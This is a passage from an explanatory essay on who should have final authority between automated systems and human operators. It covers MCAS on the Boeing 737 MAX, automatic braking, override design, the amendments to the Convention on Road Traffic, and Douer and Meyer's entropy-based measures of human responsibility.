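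The accidents also allow an unusually close comparison of a false warning with a false action, because the same bad reading that caused the false action also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. On the evening before the Lion Air accident, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped them work out what to do, and they switched off the motor, which stopped the false action. The false warning continued for most of the flight, but the crew could tolerate the distraction and landed safely in Jakarta.

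US regulators allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with three changes to MCAS. The system now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, which lowers P("U"|S). It acts only once each time the sensors show the nose too high, which limits the harm from a false reading that gets through. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column, so it is a form of soft protection.

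## Deciding who has the last word and who is responsible

Pilots can override both the modified MCAS and the F-16's automatic recovery, but the unconscious student pilot could not have given the machine permission to take control. The probability models help decide whether a machine may take over without a command, but the answer also depends on views about control and blame.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a machine sometimes may. Their argument rests on four premises:

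1. People sometimes fail to do what a situation requires, or do something it rules out.
2. A warning does not always produce the right response in time.
3. The machine judges the situation and the person's behaviour well enough.
4. Safety matters more than keeping the person in command at every moment.

The conclusion follows only for situations in which all four hold together.

### Testing the premises

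Accident records strongly support the first premise. In four-fifths of the German accidents that Georgi and colleagues reconstructed, the driver braked too late, too lightly or not at all.

The second premise also has good evidence, since American crash records suggest a response probability of no more than about 0.54. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a computer simulation of drivers using adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. On long, uneventful drives, the simulated drivers came to rely on the automation and paid less attention. When the car ahead then braked hard, an alert alone led to significantly more accidents than an alert with automatic braking. This result depends on the modellers' assumptions about how attention declines.

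But a failed warning does not mean that the machine must take over. In the Bosch forecast, half of automatic braking's advantage over a warning came from adding force when the driver braked, which left the decision to brake with the driver.

Inagaki and Sheridan's equations cannot establish the third premise, because they leave out base rates and the harm each kind of error causes. When a designer includes these, the premise probably holds for automatic braking in cars, but it does not hold for the original MCAS.

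The fourth premise is a value judgment. If safety always came first, a car could refuse to start in fog, which few drivers would accept. A weaker version is enough for the argument, namely that giving up control for a few seconds is a small loss compared with a serious crash. A designer can include that loss when deciding when the machine should intervene, but no experiment can show how much weight it should get.

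### The case for final human authority

In a 1997 book that Inagaki quotes, Billings argued that the user nearly always knows more than the machine about the state of the world and what it implies. For example, a driver may notice a police officer waving traffic through, and knows why they are making the journey.

When the machine and the person disagree, the person can be right more often. In the braking example, only 0.9% of triggers are correct. In nearly all the others, the driver was right not to brake or was already braking. But being right more often does not settle who should have authority, because failing to brake when necessary and braking unnecessarily do unequal harm. In the earlier comparison, the design that warned first and braked later had the lowest expected loss, although more than nine in ten of its automatic stops were false.

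Billings and David Woods, another proponent of human-centred automation, also argued that operators who must answer for an outcome need the power to control it. Without that power, they have a duty but lack the authority to fulfil it. Douer and Meyer's *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* describes this as a responsibility-authority double bind.

This is a strong objection to letting a machine take control while the person takes the blame. It does not show that the person must keep control, because the law could hold the manufacturer responsible for what the machine does. Formal authority also doesn't remove the double bind if the person has no time to use it. But until the law makes the manufacturer responsible, a rule that gives the person the last word offers them some protection against blame for the machine's mistakes.

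Inagaki replies that Billings's argument suits airline pilots better than drivers. Pilots keep training throughout their careers, while drivers usually receive no further instruction once they have a licence. Drivers' abilities may decline with age, and their condition can change from hour to hour. They also have much less time than pilots to judge a warning. Machines also improve, so a rule that suited older machines may not suit newer ones.

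The time available seems to matter more than training in deciding who should have the last word. Fighter pilots are highly trained, yet the US Air Force lets a machine take over from them just before impact. Training is most valuable when the machine is wrong. The crew who landed the faulty Lion Air aircraft safely had to recognise which system was pushing the nose down and know how to stop it. Few car drivers could diagnose a comparable fault.

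### Acting for people and stopping them

Inagaki expects people to object mainly to machines that stop them from doing what they want, and drivers in some simulator experiments accepted automatic braking more readily than blocked steering. But a designer cannot simply label a system as one that helps or one that blocks, because the same system can do either, depending on what the person intends, which the machine can only infer. Automatic braking helps a driver who is looking at a phone, but interferes with one who is about to steer round the obstacle. Boeing designed MCAS to push the nose down when needed, but after a false reading it worked against pilots who were trying to climb.

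Blocking can also serve the person's own aims, as when a car ignores the accelerator because the driver has pressed it by mistake. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), in which someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. Mill thought that others could hold the person back without really infringing their liberty, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If harm was possible but not certain, he thought others should only warn the person, unless the person was a child, delirious or too absorbed to think properly.

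A driver steering towards an unseen car is much like the person about to cross Mill's unsafe bridge, since neither wants the result. The machine can rarely detect danger with certainty, which favours a warning on Mill's view, but he was discussing people who risked only themselves. A driver who changes lanes into traffic also endangers others, so the driver's willingness to take the risk cannot alone determine whether the machine should intervene.

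### What an override gives back

Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept blocking if they can take authority back from the machine, as soft protection allows. But soft protection gives the override to the driver whose error caused the block.

An override is useful if drivers cancel wrong interventions much more often than correct ones. In a million lane changes, of which 1,000 are dangerous, hard protection with the earlier error rates correctly blocks 855 and wrongly blocks about 18,000. With soft protection, drivers push through 20% of the correct blocks, which brings back 171 accidents. If they also push through 90% of the wrong blocks, the override restores about 16,200 safe lane changes, or about 95 for each accident it allows.

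If a driver who loses a gap waits ten seconds for another, those 95 lane changes save about 16 minutes. Few people would accept a motorway collision to save 16 minutes, so convenience does not justify the override. A better justification is the rare emergency in which the driver has to swerve. Drivers may also refuse to buy or use a car they cannot overrule.

An override would be valuable in emergency braking because a false stop is dangerous, but the driver has little time to use it. A car braking at 0.8 g loses about 42 km/h in the 1.5 seconds a typical driver takes to react. An override works better against mild phantom braking, which drivers can cancel with the accelerator before the car has lost much speed.

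Letting the driver override a block brings back some of the errors the block was meant to prevent. It brings back fewer if the intervention also gives the driver new information, for example by lighting up the side of the car where the hidden vehicle is, because a driver who then overrides the block is more likely to have a good reason.

### Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle principles

Japan's government, manufacturers and researchers began the Advanced Safety Vehicle project in 1991 to develop technology that would reduce accidents. Between 1996 and 2000 they agreed on principles that make the driver responsible for safe driving. As Inagaki reports them, an assistance system should:

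- act in line with the driver's intent;
- help the driver to drive safely and steadily;
- operate under the driver's monitoring;
- avoid making the driver overconfident or too trusting;
- let the driver override it;
- pass control smoothly to the driver when the situation exceeds its abilities.

Soft protection, unlike hard protection, lets the driver override the system and so meets the override principle. Emergency braking does not fit the list well, because a driver who has missed the danger is unlikely to be monitoring the brakes. The project made an exception for highly time-critical systems, but regulators remained cautious because they feared overreliance.

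Some people in the project worried that this caution would deny drivers, especially older ones, help they needed. In December 2009 the project set up a task force to examine authority, responsibility and overreliance, including the legal questions.

### The Convention on Road Traffic

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic raises the same problem in international law. Under Article 13.1, every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control", so as to take proper care and be able to perform every necessary manoeuvre. Inagaki considers warnings fully compatible with this rule, but not machine-initiated action.

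A possible answer is that a driver looking at a phone has already lost the control the Convention demands, so automatic braking takes nothing away. This argument is less convincing for hard protection, which takes control from a driver who is using it.

The United Nations' treaty record, *Convention on Road Traffic*, shows that governments have since amended the Convention. The amendment to Article 8, accepted in October 2015, treats a system that influences driving as compatible with Article 13.1 if the system meets international technical regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A system that meets the technical regulations therefore does not need an override under the Convention.

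A further amendment, Article 34 bis, covers self-driving cars. The Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. According to the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), an automated driving system meets this requirement while in use if it complies with technical regulations and the country's own law. The amendment took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

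Article 34 bis applies only to systems that control the vehicle "on a sustained basis", so it does not cover emergency brakes that operate for a few seconds. It also does not specify who is liable after a crash. The latest amendments in the treaty record, which governments accepted in August 2024, concern other articles. The Convention has 91 parties, but Japan, China and the United States are not among them.

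Technical rules followed on 24 June 2026, when a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for self-driving cars. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to cover vehicles without traditional driver controls. A passenger in a car without a steering wheel or pedals has no ordinary way to override its driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says the rules take effect in January 2027, though WAM expected them to do so within about a month.

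A separate UN expert group has been drafting a legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. The timetable in the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a session for 8 December 2025.

### Measuring a person's share of responsibility

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer distinguish several meanings of responsibility. Role responsibility is a person's assigned duties, and causal responsibility is the person's actual influence on the outcome. Legal liability and moral responsibility are two further meanings. A supervisor can have a duty to prevent accidents, and be liable for them, while having little influence on what happens.

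Their ResQu model measures causal responsibility using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome Z whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is:

H(Z) = −Σ p × log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain in advance has an entropy of zero. Let Y stand for the machine's information, conclusions and chosen action. The person's share of responsibility is:

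share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. The person's share is zero if the machine's output fully determines the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and one if the output gives no information about the outcome.

Suppose a machine advises an operator whether to shut down a pump, and the operator makes every decision. The machine recommends a shutdown half the time. If the operator overrules both kinds of recommendation equally often, shutdowns still happen half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit.

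| Recommendations overruled, per 1,000 | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 500 | 100% |
| 200 | 72% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 50 | 29% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 0 | 0% |

In the fifth row, the operator has the last word on every shutdown but follows 99% of the recommendations. Once the recommendation is known, 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain about the decision, so the operator's causal share is only 8%.

Douer and Meyer found the same pattern in a model of an automated weapon whose human operator makes the final decision to fire. When the machine's d′ was more than twice the operator's, a rational operator's share of the responsibility fell below 20%. The share was the same whether the weapon needed the operator's approval or fired unless the operator stopped it. These arrangements resemble levels 5 and 6 on the automation scale, so the disputed step between them does not affect this measure. But the model does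 not include time. If a distracted operator failed to respond in time, the weapon would fire only in the second arrangement.

The share does not measure how valuable the person's contribution is. The operator who overrules ten recommendations in 1,000 might prevent ten disasters, while an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets a share of 100%. Someone who approves everything without looking gets a share of zero, but that hardly excuses them if looking would have revealed an error. Douer and Meyer's weapon calculations avoid this last problem by assuming that the operator uses all available information rationally.

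### Judging a single decision afterwards

Entropy describes many decisions, but an investigator usually has to judge a single one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) assigns the driver zero responsibility for emergency braking that the car started without the driver's involvement. The measure covers only the braking, so it leaves out earlier choices for which the driver may still be to blame, such as looking at a phone.

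For cases in which the person made the decision, they propose two measures. One compares how much the person's own information and the machine's contributed to the final estimate of danger. The other measures how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. Let U be the expected value of the chosen action and U* that of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^U / e^U*

In their example, the machine reports a danger, but the person's own observation strongly suggests that there is none. The machine's report alone would imply a 72% chance of danger, and the person's observation alone about 1%. Together they imply 8%. With the example's payoffs, the expected value is 7.6 for ignoring the report and −8.4 for acting on it. The person ignores the report, and the danger turns out to be real.

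The operator supplied 79% of the information behind the decision, and the outcome was bad. The decision still gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, because it was the best choice given the evidence. An investigator who knew only that the operator had ignored a correct alarm might judge the decision unreasonable.

The reasonableness score has a technical weakness in that it changes with the units used to measure value. If the chosen action is worth 0.6 units less than the best one, it scores 55%. If the investigator uses units a tenth as large, the same difference becomes 6 and the score falls to 0.25%. Investigators would have to agree on a scale before they could compare scores or use them in court.

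Courts in some places already divide damages by each party's contribution to the harm. A causal share could help an expert witness describe that contribution, but a court would still have to consider carelessness and legal duties. It might also have to consider people outside the car, such as a driver behind who had no room to stop. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) instead bases responsibility on how far one party reduces the actions open to another, which may suit such cases.

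Douer and Meyer warn that a nominal supervisor can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails. In their analysis, a person has a substantial share of the responsibility only when they contribute something the machine lacks, such as independent information or better judgment. In the pump example, giving the operator a separate pressure gauge and time to read it could increase the operator's share. Adding a second approval button would not, because the operator would still have only the machine's recommendation to rely on.
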